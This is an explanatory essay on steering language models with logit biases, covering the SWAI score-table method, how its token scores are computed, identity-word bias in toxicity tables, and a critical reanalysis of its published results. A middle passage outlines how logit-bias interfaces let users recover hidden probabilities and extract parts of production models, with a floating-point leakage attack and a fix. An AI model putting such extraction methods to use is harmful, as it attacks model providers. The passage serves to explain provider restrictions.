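The ideal bias for a token depends on all the text before it. FUDGE, an older method, trains a classifier to estimate this bias, while a score table gives each token one fixed number. Cohen and colleagues show that a fixed list of biases is exactly right only if the difference between any two tokens' ideal biases is the same in every context.

This condition often fails in ordinary language. A toxicity table that lowers the logit of "stupid" makes both "You are stupid" and "You are not stupid" less likely, as well as a news report that quotes the insult in order to condemn it. A bias towards "grateful" raises the probability of both "I am grateful" and "I would be more grateful if you had done your job". The model's own logits depend on context and correct some of this, but the bias shifts the word's probability in the same direction every time.

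Sentence structure causes a different problem. A sentence with four nested clauses can consist entirely of easy words, and a table of single tokens has no entry for nesting. The table does have an entry for the full stop, but its bias is the same after five words as after fifty.

Tokens also don't correspond one-to-one with words. OpenAI's help page gives an example of banning "time" by setting the bias to −100 for the tokens with and without a leading space. According to the page, the word can still appear with different capitalisation or as a sequence of smaller tokens. Biasing a token that forms part of a word also affects every other word that contains that token.

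A token's later consequences are harder to see, because they arise even when every score is right. Suppose a politeness table adds a δ of 1.5 to the logit of "please" and changes no other token. A request can start with "Could" or "Why", each with a probability of 0.5. The model gives "please" a probability of 0.5 after "Could you", but only 0.01 after "Why did you". Token-by-token steering still leaves the two openings at 50/50, because neither is in the table.

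The best trade-off over the whole request also weights each opening by what can follow it. The weight is 0.5 + 0.5 × 4.48 = 2.74 for "Could" and 0.99 + 0.01 × 4.48 = 1.03 for "Why", so the request should start with "Could" 73% of the time. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) gives the general calculation for a simple model in which each token depends only on the one before it. The calculation works backwards from the end of the text, computing one such weight for every token at every step. In a real language model, each token depends on the whole preceding text, so there are far too many cases to work through.

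Cohen and colleagues tested a fixed list of biases, one for each of about 128,000 tokens, on mathematics and science questions. To find the biases, they had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct write answers, checked which were correct, and raised the logits of tokens associated with correct answers, adjusting for how likely the model was to choose each token anyway. Accuracy on MATH, a set of 5,000 test problems, rose from 30.3% to 33.1%, with a margin of error of about 1.3 points on each figure. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, accuracy rose from 22.2% to 28.9%, a difference of only three correct answers out of 45.

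Cohen and colleagues also used the method to shorten answers. Llama's average answer on MATH fell from 941 tokens to 864, compared with 466 after training with LoRA. Qwen3-4B's average hardly changed. The learned biases mostly promoted stopping and compact formatting, and discouraged further explanation. They conclude that a fixed list can adjust habits that are similar across contexts but can't supply the reasoning for a particular problem. Reading level is probably closer to such a habit, at least for vocabulary, but they didn't test it.

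Their paper also proves a minimum improvement for a fixed list, but the guarantee is too loose to help here. For a 650-token text scored as a success or failure, the guaranteed improvement is above zero only if the list's combined error over the vocabulary stays below about 0.03 at every step.

### Looking ahead and trying again

Computing the ideal bias directly requires finishing the text many times. With 100 candidate tokens and 20 trial continuations for each, a program would have to generate about 420 million tokens to write one 650-token article.

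*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) avoids this with a value function, which takes a partly written response and estimates the expected reward of the finished one if the original model writes the rest. The program can then compare candidate tokens by the reward they are likely to lead to, while a penalty on divergence limits how far each step moves from the original model. Getting these estimates usually requires training another model.

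Resampling generates complete texts and keeps the first one that has the attribute, so it doesn't need to predict how an unfinished text will turn out. If the labels are correct, the accepted texts follow exactly the distribution given by Bayes' rule. The average number of attempts is 1 divided by the success rate, so 4 for an attribute that appears in 25% of texts and 100 for one that appears in 1%. Other methods generate several drafts in parallel, drop the weak ones partway through and copy the promising ones.

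Combining a bias with resampling reduces the number of attempts needed. If the bias raises the success rate from 1% to 25%, the average falls from 100 attempts to 4. But the accepted texts still have the bias's side effects, so they no longer follow the ideal distribution.

### Who can adjust logits in late 2026

A fixed bias needs only an interface that accepts a list of tokens and the number to add to each token's logit. A method that changes which tokens it biases at each step needs code that runs inside the generation loop, usually called a logits processor.

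Commercial providers offer the first kind of access on some models but generally don't offer the second. OpenAI still documents `logit_bias` for supported models in its Chat Completions interface. GPT-6 restricts sampling settings, but developers can avoid the restrictions by turning reasoning off, which OpenAI allows in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Anthropic also restricts sampling settings in Claude Fable 5.2.

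Google's list of settings for Gemini doesn't include logit bias, and Gemini 3.6 Flash ignores temperature, top-k and top-p. When a developer asked for a logit bias setting on Google's forum, in a thread called *We need a logit_bias parameter*, the person who replied promised to pass it on as a feature request.

One reason for providers to be careful with logit biases is that users can use them to recover probabilities the provider never reported. *Language Model Inversion* (2023) describes how. Suppose an interface returns only the top token, "help". A user adds a bias to "assist" and, by repeatedly halving the range, finds that the output switches at a bias of 1. The logits of the two tokens must therefore differ by 1. Repeating this for the whole vocabulary recovers every next-token probability.

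*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) studied interfaces that let users bias logits and see the probabilities of the top few tokens. A large bias lifts any chosen token into that list, where the user can read its value and subtract the bias. Repeating this for every token gives the complete logits for a prompt. With complete logits for enough prompts, an attacker can work out part of the model.

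Withholding the probabilities doesn't fully hide the logits. Adding biases normally reveals only the differences between logits, since adding the same amount to all of them leaves the output unchanged. But Chen and Gong (2026) found in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* that rounding reveals the absolute values too. Computers round large numbers more coarsely than small ones, so the rounding error from adding a bias depends on the size of the original logit. Under their assumptions about the arithmetic and the range of the logits, at most 52 requests are enough to recover a pair of logits exactly from the returned tokens alone. Subtracting the largest logit before adding the biases can prevent this leak.

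Providers may also be concerned that a bias could affect a reasoning model's hidden working, where banning a common word might spoil the answer. They may worry about misuse too, since An and colleagues warn that a score table can be built to strengthen a harmful trait as well as to reduce it.

Open-source software has fewer restrictions. Cohen and colleagues list vLLM, llama.cpp and LM Studio, which run open-weight models, among the programs that document a logit-bias setting. vLLM also accepts custom logits processors. They designed their method for models that users can reach only through an interface, but ran their tests in vLLM. Their list of 128,000 biases would have exceeded OpenAI's 2023 limit of 300 biased tokens per request. Jin, Dugan and Callison-Burch (2025) faced a similar obstacle in *Toward Beginner-Friendly LLMs for Language Learning*, which compares ways to simplify the language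 of a Japanese conversation partner. They tested prompting on both GPT-4 and the open-weight Qwen2.5 72B, but could run FUDGE only on Qwen because it needs the full next-token distribution.

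## Building a token score table from labelled text

Logit steering needs a rule for which tokens to favour. SWAI uses a score table, built once by counting tokens in labelled text. A token scores high for a class if it is more common in that class than in the others and occurs often enough that the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

### From counts to scores

The program builds one table for each of the three reading levels. For the elementary table, it compares the elementary articles with the intermediate and advanced articles taken together, and it does the same for the other two levels. This is called a one-against-the-rest comparison.

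The comparison uses odds. A token's odds in a class are its count divided by the count of all the other tokens in that class:

log-odds = ln(odds in the target class) − ln(odds in the other classes)

A positive result means the token is more typical of the target class, and 0 means it is equally common in both. But a token that never occurs in the other classes has odds of 0 there, which would make its log-odds infinite. An and colleagues avoid this with a Dirichlet prior, which in practice means adding a small number of imaginary occurrences to every count:

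odds = (c + a) / (N + A − c − a)

Here c is the token's count in the class, N is the number of tokens in the class, a is the token's imaginary count and A is the sum of all imaginary counts. An and colleagues set a to 0.01 times the token's total count across all classes.

Suppose the target class has 10,000 tokens and the other classes have 20,000, so A is 300. One word occurs 60 times in the target class and 30 times elsewhere, which makes a equal to 0.9. Its odds are 60.9 / 10,239.1 in the target class and 30.9 / 20,269.1 elsewhere. The first is 3.9 times the second, so the log-odds ratio is 1.36.

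Another word occurs 3 times in the target class and never elsewhere. Its odds are 199 times as high in the target class, so its log-odds are 5.29. It therefore scores much higher than the first word as a sign of the target class, although it might just be a surname from one article.

Three occurrences are very weak evidence. The target class contains a third of all the tokens, so a word with no connection to reading level has a 1 in 27 chance of landing there all three times. Out of 1,000 such words, about 37 would appear only in the target class. If the table ranked tokens by log-odds, these words would fill the top ranks, and the program would favour irrelevant words, such as surnames, when simplifying an article.

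The last step therefore divides the log-odds by their standard error, an estimate of how much they would vary by chance:

standard error = √(1 / (c in target + a) + 1 / (c elsewhere + a))

z = log-odds / standard error

The standard error is 0.22 for the first word and 5.80 for the second, so their z-scores are about 6.2 and 0.9.

### A statistic from political science

This method comes from *Fightin' Words* (Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn, 2008), a study of how to find the words that distinguish political parties. Its main example was US Senate speeches about abortion from 1999 and 2000. When words were ranked by the difference in their share of each party's speech, common words filled the lists, and "to" ranked as the most Democratic word. Ranking by odds had the opposite problem of favouring rare words. The odds of using a form of "baby" were 5.4 times as high for Republicans as for Democrats,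 which makes sense, but for "April" they were 7.4 times as high.

Dividing by the standard error brought words about babies and women to the top. Some common words, such as "the" and "of", still ranked higher than Monroe and colleagues thought they should. When they used a stronger prior based on Senate speeches about many topics, "the", "you", "not", "of" and "be" dropped out of the top 20 Republican words. "Infant" and "brutal" were among the words that replaced them.

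A table for steering style often needs to include common words. *Lexicons for Sentiment, Affect, and Connotation*, a textbook chapter, reports the same statistic for restaurant reviews on Yelp. One-star reviews had more uses of "no" and "not" as well as "awful", and five-star reviews had more uses of "very" and "always" as well as "great". Monroe and colleagues advise against the common shortcut of deleting such function words before counting, because in their example it would have removed "her".

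### What a z-score measures

A z-score combines the size of a difference with the certainty that it exists, so it can rank tokens in unexpected ways. The table adds two more words to the example and repeats the calculation with a prior 100 times as strong.

| Count in target | Count elsewhere | Log-odds | Standard error | z | z with prior scale 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 30 | 1.36 | 0.22 | 6.2 | 3.7 |
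| 3 | 0 | 5.29 | 5.80 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| 60 | 0 | 5.30 | 1.30 | 4.1 | 5.8 |
| 600 | 1,000 | 0.19 | 0.05 | 3.7 | 2.0 |

The word in the third row occurs 60 times in the target class and never elsewhere, but it scores lower than the word in the first row, which also occurs 30 times elsewhere. This is because the weak prior adds only 0.6 imaginary occurrences in the other classes, which makes the standard error very large. Monroe and colleagues' formula for the standard error assumes that the real counts are much larger than the imaginary ones, which can't be true of a count of 0. With a prior scale of 0.01, a token found only in the target class needs 15 occurrences to reach a z-score of 2.

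A stronger prior puts the two words in the expected order but also shrinks the differences between classes. An and Han tried several prior scales on politeness requests and got the best accuracy at 0.01, so the odd ranking of exclusive tokens may not matter much in practice.

The word in the last row makes up 6% of the target class's text and 5% of the rest. The difference is small, but the word is so common that its z-score is 3.7. Four times as much text with the same proportions would double every z-score, so a score of 10 means different things in tables built from different amounts of text. The ideal bias depends on how much a token changes the chance of success, which is closer to what the log-odds measure.

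### The published tables

An and colleagues list the 50 highest-scoring tokens for each class. These are the top entries for the two ends of the reading and politeness scales.

| Class | Highest-scoring tokens |
|---|---|
| Elementary | people (13.74), full stop (12.93), very (8.46), they (8.36), million (7.96) |
| Advanced | being (6.86), as (6.65), by (6.12), out (5.76), comma (5.60) |
| Polite | Thanks (11.89), help (10.29), for (9.31), please (8.69), you (8.20) |
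| Impolite | why (10.07), Why (8.59), 't (7.29), Why without a leading space (7.11), not (6.09) |

Much of this is what a teacher or editor would expect. Elementary articles have shorter sentences, so full stops make up more of their tokens, while advanced articles have more commas. In the politeness table, "please", which appears inside a sentence, is fourth on the polite list, while "Please", which appears at the start, isn't in the top 50.

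The advanced list contains few words about any particular topic, since all three versions of an article tell the same story. It includes "which", "while" and "though", which introduce clauses, and word endings such as "ed" and "ing". An and Han argue that the endings reflect passives and participles, so that favouring single tokens can produce more complex sentences. That is plausible for "being" and "by". The endings may also simply reflect rare words, since a tokenizer usually splits rare words and keeps common ones whole. "Launched", for example, is a single token with its own place on the list.

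No table covers the whole vocabulary, because some tokens never occur in the labelled texts. These tokens have no entry and are given a score of 0. In An and colleagues' experiments, 14–19% of the tokens that received the bias had no entry when the target was a reading level, and 28–36% had none when it was politeness, where the labelled texts are only two sentences long.

### Topic, genre and leftover markup

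The statistic picks up any difference between the classes, including differences unrelated to the attribute. The top tokens for neutral requests are "<" (5.08) and "url" (4.71), and the list also includes ">" and "wik". These are probably pieces of links and wiki markup. Neutral requests may well contain more links, but favouring "<" and "url" won't make an email sound more neutral.

The scores also reflect Wikipedia's subject matter. "Revert" and "edit" are on the impolite list, presumably because editors argue about reverted edits, and "map" and "maps" are on the polite list. A company that used this table to make its customer emails more polite would also make its model slightly more likely to mention maps.

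Even the reading-level articles, which control for topic, contain editing quirks. "Million" and "billion" are among the top ten elementary tokens, while "m" and "bn" are second and third on the intermediate list. The editors seem to have spelled out the abbreviations for beginners, which is a real difference between the levels but a single editorial habit.

The toxicity table has the most serious problem, because its two classes come from different kinds of writing. The toxic list has insults and swear words, but also "you", "I", "my" and several kinds of quotation mark, which are common in any conversation. The non-toxic list resembles a news report, with "government", "officials", "announced", "percent", a dollar sign and all ten digits. Favouring the non-toxic tokens could make a reply less toxic by making it less personal. It could also lead the model to add figures, which change the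 content and may be wrong.

An advantage of the table over a trained classifier is that a person can delete its worst entries by hand. Removing the markup from the labelled texts before counting would be better still. Monroe and colleagues raise the more general concern that every word receives some weight, so chance differences can affect whatever uses the scores. They tested a prior that sets most scores to exactly 0. On senators' speeches congratulating sports teams, where the parties shouldn't differ, it gave only a handful of words a nonzero score.

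### Words for groups of people

The toxic list also includes "her" (29.19), "black" (15.40), "woman" (15.32), "she" (15.25) and "women" (14.52). It contains "him" and "man" too, but not "he" or "white".

There are at least two reasons for this. Abusive text often targets women and minorities, so these words really are more common in it. The Perspective API, which produced the labels, also tends to overrate the toxicity of harmless mentions of some groups. We can't separate these two causes by counting tokens. Gehman and colleagues found a correlation of 0.10 between a prompt's toxicity score and the presence of "woman", "gay" or "black", compared with 0.04 for "man", "straight" or "white". Both are much weaker than the 0.43 for swear words, but even a weak association can have a high z-score if there is enough text.

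With only two classes, a token with a high toxic score, such as "woman", has a low non-toxic score, so it ranks near the bottom when the program steers away from toxicity. Suppose "woman" has a 20% probability of being the next word in a sentence about a prize-winner, and the program adds 1.5 to the logits of other tokens that together have 40%. The probability of "woman" falls to about 8%, although nothing in the sentence is toxic. Over many texts, women and minorities could be mentioned less often, while the measured toxicity would stay the same or even improve.

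Studies of other detoxification methods suggest that the risk is real. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models (2021)* describes models trained on web text filtered to remove documents with high Perspective scores. A model trained without the filter predicted Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors almost equally well. Filtering made predictions worse for both, but more so for women. Among the ethnic groups tested, predictions worsened most for text about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted best. Of the strictest model's outputs that still scored above 0.5 for toxicity, 30.2% contained the word "gay".

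*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices (2021)* reports a similar pattern for PPLM, a method that uses a classifier to adjust a model's activations. Perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on non-toxic text in White-aligned English and by a factor of 4.3 on non-toxic text that mentioned minority identities. Both papers also report extra harm to African American English.

Neither paper tested a score table, which doesn't change the model's training, so the size of the effect could be quite different. But the cause, biased labels, is the same. Setting the scores of "woman" and "black" to 0 would help, though tokens with positive scores would still rank above them. Counting how often steered and unsteered texts mention each group would test for the effect directly.

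### Why middle classes have few distinctive tokens

An and Han counted how many tokens stand out in each class. Their models use different tokenizers from SWAI's, but the top scores are very similar.

| Class | Tokens with z above 2 | Above 3 | Above 5 | Highest z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary | 206 | 88 | 23 | 13.67 |
| Intermediate | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3.12 |
| Advanced | 183 | 42 | 6 | 6.95 |
| Polite | 158 | 53 | 14 | 11.91 |
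| Neutral | 70 | 15 | 1 | 6.08 |
| Impolite | 193 | 49 | 9 | 10.09 |

When each class is compared against the rest, the intermediate class has almost no high-scoring words for a program to favour. Suppose each level has 10,000 tokens, and a word occurs 10 times in the elementary texts, 20 times in the intermediate ones and 30 times in the advanced ones. Its z-score is −2.6 for elementary and 2.7 for advanced, but 0 for intermediate because 20 is the average of 10 and 30. Any word that becomes steadily more common with difficulty will also score about 0 for intermediate, however useful it is for telling the levels apart.

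A word can score high for the middle class only if it is more common there than at both ends. In the textbook chapter's charts of online reviews, "somewhat" and "fairly" fit this pattern because they are most common in middling reviews, while "excellent" is most common in the best ones. The intermediate reading list has a few possible equivalents, such as "mainly" (2.11) and "partly" (1.65), but their scores are low.

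Comparing intermediate texts only with elementary ones would produce more distinctive tokens. But these would mostly be the same tokens that mark advanced texts, so a strong bias towards them would make the output too advanced. Intermediate text uses harder words in moderation, which a list of favoured words can't specify.

An and Han also used Jaccard similarity to measure how much the tables overlap. This is the number of tokens two lists share divided by the number of distinct tokens across both. For the top 100 tokens, the similarity was 0.020 between intermediate and advanced and 0 for the other two pairs. For the top 1,000, it was 0.026 between intermediate and advanced, 0.016 between elementary and intermediate, and 0 between elementary and advanced.

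They argue that this overlap explains why the intermediate and advanced levels are easy to confuse. The overlap is consistent with that, but a similarity of 0.020 means the lists share only about 4 tokens out of 100. Since only 4 intermediate tokens have a z-score above 2, most of that list is also close to noise. The shortage of distinctive tokens seems a better explanation than the overlap.

The number of distinctive tokens doesn't fully explain how reliably a style can be produced, either. An and Han found that impolite requests were harder to produce reliably than polite ones, although the impolite table has more tokens with scores above 2. Some of this difficulty may be measurement error, since their judge model was also unreliable on impolite requests written by people.

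### Learning the scores instead of counting

Before SWAI, researchers had already given tokens fixed attribute scores, but they learned those scores through training. *Affect-LM (2017)* added a learned emotion term to each word's score before the softmax. A multiplier called affect strength controlled how emotional the text became. Gehman and colleagues built on this idea with vocabulary shifting, which they tested on GPT-2.

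Vocabulary shifting gives every token two learned numbers, one for toxic text and one for non-toxic text. Gehman and colleagues kept GPT-2 fixed and trained only these numbers, so that the model better predicted about 150,000 documents of each kind. To steer the model, they multiplied the non-toxic numbers by 3 and added them to the logits at every step.

Counting compares how often a token such as "stupid" occurs in each class, whatever the words around it. Training only has to correct GPT-2's errors, so the score for "stupid" can be smaller if GPT-2 already gives the word a high probability after an angry opening. This should reduce double counting when the program adds the scores to the model's logits. However, trained scores are fitted to one model, while a table of counts works for any model with the same tokenizer.

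The results with non-toxic prompts were modest.

| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 without steering | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Banning a list of offensive words | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Vocabulary shifting | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Further training on non-toxic text | 0.37 | 0.23 |

Vocabulary shifting did slightly better than banning words outright, and it raised perplexity on ordinary web text only from 18.04 to 19.00. But it removed far less toxicity than further training did, which suggests that much of the toxicity the API detected depended on more than individual word choices.

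An and colleagues compared SWAI with prompting and with two methods that use auxiliary models, but not with vocabulary shifting. So it is unclear whether computing the scores by counting is less accurate than learning them. The comparison would be fairly easy to run, because both methods could use the same labelled texts and model.

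## Applying the score table at each step: the SWAI method

SWAI does little work at each step because the score table is already built. It looks up the model's most likely tokens in the table, selects the half that scores highest for the target, and raises their logits by a fixed amount. In tests on two base models, this changed reading level and politeness much more reliably than a prompt did, although the two methods weren't tested under equal conditions.

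### The algorithm

An and colleagues start from a table for one target, such as elementary articles. At each step, the program does the following:

1. It takes the 100 tokens with the highest logits. These form the candidate set.
2. It looks up each candidate's score in the table and selects the 50 highest. These form the favoured set.
3. It adds a δ of 1.5 to the logit of every token in the favoured set and leaves all other logits alone.
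4. It applies the softmax and draws the next token.

This example shows one step with six candidates instead of 100, so three receive the bias. The text so far is "The company plans to". The scores for "buy" and "make" come from the published elementary table, and the other figures are invented. The example ignores temperature and truncation.

| Candidate | Logit | Elementary score | Probability before | New logit | Probability after |
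|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| launch | 3.0 | −3.4 | 41.4% | 3.0 | 17.9% |
| buy | 2.5 | 4.17 | 25.1% | 4.0 | 48.6% |
| acquire | 2.0 | −0.5 | 15.2% | 2.0 | 6.6% |
| make | 1.5 | 5.64 | 9.2% | 3.0 | 17.9% |
| expand | 1.0 | −1.0 | 5.6% | 1.0 | 2.4% |
| sell | 0.5 | no entry | 3.4% | 2.0 | 6.6% |

"Buy" replaces "launch" as the most likely word, as a teacher would want. But "make" gets the same bias as "buy" despite its higher score, because the program uses the scores only to rank the candidates. "Sell" gets the bias too, because the program counts its missing entry as 0, which ranks it above three words with negative scores.

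A fixed δ ignores the size of the scores, so it is less efficient than a bias proportional to them. But z-scores grow with the amount of labelled text, so a proportional bias would need a new multiplier for every table, which a fixed δ avoids.

Since only differences between logits matter, adding 1.5 to the upper half of the candidates has the same effect on their relative probabilities as subtracting 1.5 from the lower half. SWAI therefore steers as much by avoiding low-scoring tokens as by promoting high-scoring ones, especially for politeness, where about a third of the favoured tokens had no entry in the score table.

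The program also favours half of the candidates at every step, whether or not any of them suits the target. After "The company plans", the next word will almost certainly be "to", but the other 99 candidates, mostly implausible, still determine where the line between the two halves falls. If two words share 95% of the probability and both land in the upper half, the bias only raises their combined share to 98.8%. Ranking only the plausible candidates, such as those that survive a top-p cut, might put the line in a more useful place.

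The model still determines grammar and meaning because SWAI adjusts only the logits of words in the candidate set. If the model ranks a very elementary word 101st, that word's logit is unchanged, however high its score.

### The tests

An and colleagues tested SWAI on the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 1B. The models rewrote news articles at three reading levels and Wikipedia requests at three levels of politeness. In a third test, SWAI steered the models towards toxic or non-toxic text. The maximum output length was 50 tokens for politeness and toxicity, and between 650 and 1,000 for articles. The experimenters set temperature and top-p, and also penalised repeated three-token sequences, which makes the models less likely to get stuck repeating a favoured phrase.

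The experiments compared SWAI with prompting and with two methods from 2021, GeDi and DExperts, which take their control signal from extra trained language models. OpenAI's GPT-4o labeled each output.

The table shows the results for the 8B model. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, and lower perplexity usually means more fluent text.

| Attribute | Method | Accuracy | Macro F1 | Kappa | Perplexity |
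|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading level | Prompting | 37.1% | 0.363 | 0.052 | 12.0 |
| Reading level | GeDi | 39.0% | 0.392 | 0.091 | 11.9 |
| Reading level | DExperts | 35.1% | 0.173 | 0.000 | 13.1 |
| Reading level | SWAI | 84.5% | 0.845 | 0.768 | 8.9 |
| Politeness | Prompting | 56.7% | 0.569 | 0.351 | 18.6 |
| Politeness | GeDi | 22.1% | 0.217 | 0.083 | 52.0 |
| Politeness | DExperts | 68.8% | 0.628 | 0.412 | 15.6 |
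| Politeness | SWAI | 77.2% | 0.730 | 0.594 | 25.9 |

On reading level, only SWAI did much better than chance. The three levels were equally common, so a model that copied every article unchanged would score about 33%. Prompting scored 37.1%, which is little evidence that it controlled reading level.

The gain on politeness was smaller, and perplexity rose from 18.6 to 25.9. The judge was also less confident about SWAI's politeness outputs than about those from prompting. An and colleagues suggest that this is because SWAI expresses politeness in more natural and varied ways. Given the higher perplexity, another explanation may be that some of the requests were odd. With the 1B model, though, perplexity fell from 38.8 to 31.9, so SWAI doesn't always make requests less predictable.

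The smaller model did worse than the larger one on reading level, at 71.1% compared with 28.9% for prompting. On politeness it reached 79.2% compared with 49.5% for prompting, about the same as the larger model. An and colleagues attribute the difference between the two tasks to length. An article has to stay at one reading level for hundreds of tokens, while a polite request may need only a greeting and a "please".

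Reading-level accuracy also varied by target. The next table gives the share of outputs with the requested label. In the open-ended test, the model received one or two opening sentences and continued freely.

| Target | 8B, rewriting | 8B, open-ended | 1B, rewriting | 1B, open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary | 87.6% | 83.4% | 72.0% | 78.0% |
| Intermediate | 77.4% | 68.4% | 60.7% | 58.7% |
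| Advanced | 88.6% | 82.6% | 80.7% | 74.0% |
| All | 84.5% | 78.1% | 71.1% | 70.2% |

Intermediate is the hardest target in every column, as the lack of distinctive intermediate tokens would suggest. Even so, 77.4% succeeded, which may be partly because of how the judge is instructed. GPT-4o is instructed to choose elementary or advanced when it finds enough strong signals of that level, and intermediate otherwise. A text with no strong features of either level therefore counts as intermediate, and avoiding words typical of those two levels may be enough to produce one.

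### Toxicity

For toxicity, SWAI had an accuracy of 78.3%, a precision of 97.6%, a recall of 38.5% and an F1 of 0.552. DExperts had a slightly lower accuracy (76.9%) but a higher F1 (0.585), so neither method is clearly better on the published figures.

The two F1 scores are probably not the same measure. SWAI's figures fit a test of 300 texts, with 104 toxic targets and 196 non-toxic ones:

| Target | Labelled toxic | Labelled non-toxic |
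|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 40 | 64 |
| Non-toxic | 1 | 195 |

These counts reproduce SWAI's published precision and recall, and its published F1 of 0.552 if F1 is calculated for the toxic class alone. DExperts' figures fit 78 texts only if its precision, recall and F1 are averages over both classes. Averaged the same way, SWAI's F1 is about 0.70, well above DExperts' 0.585. This reconstruction is inferred from rounded percentages, but it reproduces every figure in both rows.

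When the target was non-toxic, SWAI produced one toxic text in 196, and prompting's figures are consistent with none in 200. Almost no unwanted toxicity remained to be removed, so SWAI's advantage over prompting comes entirely from writing toxic text on request, which it did in 40 of 104 cases, compared with 1 in 200 for prompting. Someone who wants to make a model less toxic learns little from this. They need a test on prompts that often lead to toxic continuations, with and without the bias. The result does support the warning by An and colleagues that the method works in either direction.

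### Problems with the comparison

The comparison with prompting favored SWAI mainly because it used base models, which follow instructions poorly. The reading-level prompt consisted of an instruction to paraphrase the article at a named level, the article's text and the words "Rewritten version:". It included no example rewrites, although base models usually continue a pattern of examples better than they follow an instruction, so prompting was likely to score low.

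In An and Han's tests of the diffusion version, prompting an instruction-tuned model for politeness gave 63.2% accuracy, and the score table gave 64.0%. For reading level, the table kept a large lead, 56.5% compared with 34.9%. Diffusion models generate text differently, so these figures aren't conclusive for Llama, but they suggest that the politeness result depends heavily on the weak baseline and the reading-level result less so.

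The number of outputs also seems to differ between methods. An and colleagues don't give sample sizes, but the percentages limit what they could be. All four accuracies for prompting match whole-number counts out of 97. For example, 36/97 is 37.11% and 55/97 is 56.70%. All eight accuracies for GeDi and DExperts match whole-number counts out of 77. SWAI's reading-level figures fit 1,500 outputs for the 8B model and 450 for the 1B model, and its politeness figures fit 250 or a multiple of it.

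If these sizes are right, the accuracy of prompting on reading level has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, which is small compared with the 47-point gap. The 20-point gap on politeness is also too large for chance alone to explain. But chance alone could explain SWAI's 8-point lead over DExperts on politeness, because the margin of error on that difference is about 12 points.

The mix of targets probably also differed. If the three classes are equally common among the targets, the agreement expected by chance is one third, whatever labels the judge gives. For politeness, the published accuracy and kappa for prompting give a chance agreement of 33%. The figures for SWAI give 44% with the 8B model and 50% with the 1B model, so one class, most likely neutral, must have made up a large share of SWAI's targets.

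Because the targets are so uneven, accuracy probably exaggerates SWAI's lead on politeness, and macro F1 is a better measure. For the 8B model, macro F1 was 0.730 with SWAI and 0.569 with prompting, a gap of 16 points compared with 20 for accuracy. The 1B model had higher accuracy than the 8B model (79.2%) but slightly lower macro F1 (0.709), so it probably wasn't any better at politeness.

The results for the two older methods, DExperts and GeDi, look unreliable. As printed, DExperts' reading-level figures fit a test in which every output had the same target level. If the precision and recall columns are swapped, they also fit a test in which the judge gave every output the same label. For instance, if the judge called all 77 outputs elementary and 27 of them were supposed to be, the accuracy would be 35.1%, the F1 0.173 and the kappa 0. In that case DExperts had no control over reading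 level. GeDi was close to chance on both attributes, and its perplexity on politeness was twice SWAI's. These results may reflect how GeDi was set up here more than the method itself.

SWAI limited elementary articles to 650 tokens, intermediate ones to 800 and advanced ones to 1,000. A base model often keeps writing until it reaches the limit, so length alone could reveal the target to the judge, GPT-4o. The judge's instructions don't mention length, and a longer text in short, plain sentences should still count as elementary, but using the same limit for all three levels would have removed the doubt.

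### Test texts and score tables

A table built from the same texts that the model later rewrites could contain clues about them. An and colleagues don't describe a separate test set. OneStopEnglish has only 567 texts, and the 8B results are consistent with 500 outputs for each level. If those outputs came from 500 different source texts, keeping those texts separate would have left at most 67 for building the tables.

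The published scores look too high for so little text. "People" has a score of 13.74 in the elementary table. With 67 texts divided evenly between the levels, it could reach that score only by making up more than 1% of all elementary tokens, however rare it was in the other levels. It is much more likely that the tables were built from most of the corpus, including the test articles.

The overlap probably helped only a little. Each table has one number per token, pooled over nearly 190 articles, so it can't store how an editor simplified a particular story. It can include a few words specific to one article, such as a name that the elementary version repeats more often, but the z-score keeps rare words low in the ranking. An and colleagues also chose δ on the same corpus, but they compared only four values, so this can't have added much to the 84.5% accuracy either.

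It is less clear which task the 84.5% belongs to. In the October revision of the paper, it is the result for rewriting, but in the January version the same figures for each level appear as results for open-ended continuation. The October revision has new, lower figures for continuation, but its commentary still describes advanced as the most accurate level for both models, which was true only of the old figures. In the new ones, elementary is the most accurate.

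At least one of the two labels must be wrong. If the January label is right, SWAI continued texts freely while prompting had to rewrite whole articles, so the 84.5% and 37.1% figures come from different tasks. If the October label is right, the January table was mistaken and the two figures can be compared.

The January version also groups SWAI's outputs by the level of the source article, and the results give more reason to take the question seriously. GPT-4o labelled 61.7% of the outputs from elementary articles as elementary and 68.6% of those from advanced articles as advanced. If the model had rewritten articles of each level equally often to all three targets, a perfect method would give 33% in both cases. Under the same assumption, the observed percentages would limit overall accuracy to about 79%.

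So either the 84.5% came from other outputs, or the targets matched the source's level more than a third of the time, in which case some successes would have needed no steering. Publishing the outputs with their sources and targets would show which is true. In the January analysis, the source had little influence on politeness, which makes sense because changing a few words can make a short request polite but can't make a complicated article simple.

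### Replacing the table

SWAI's result depends on which score table it uses. A weak baseline can inflate the gap between SWAI and prompting, but it can't explain this dependence. An and colleagues tested for it by shuffling the scores and by swapping tables between classes. A shuffled table still adds 1.5 to half of the candidates, but which half no longer depends on the target. If any change to the logits made the judge more likely to pick the right label, shuffling would do no harm. They conclude that the gains come from the scores for the specific target.

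This evidence is stronger than the comparison with the other methods because only the scores change, while the model, the size of the bias and the number of favoured tokens stay the same. Poor instruction-following and the judge's tendencies affect the runs with real and shuffled tables equally. The one weakness that shuffling would not control for is an overlap between the tables and the test articles, since shuffling destroys any information about the articles along with the information about style.

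In a second analysis, An and colleagues took the 500 highest-scoring tokens for each reading level and measured their share of the generated text, compared with text from the model without steering. Steering towards a level increased the share of that level's tokens and reduced the share of the other two. The result held for other list sizes. With prompting, every share changed by less than 0.05.

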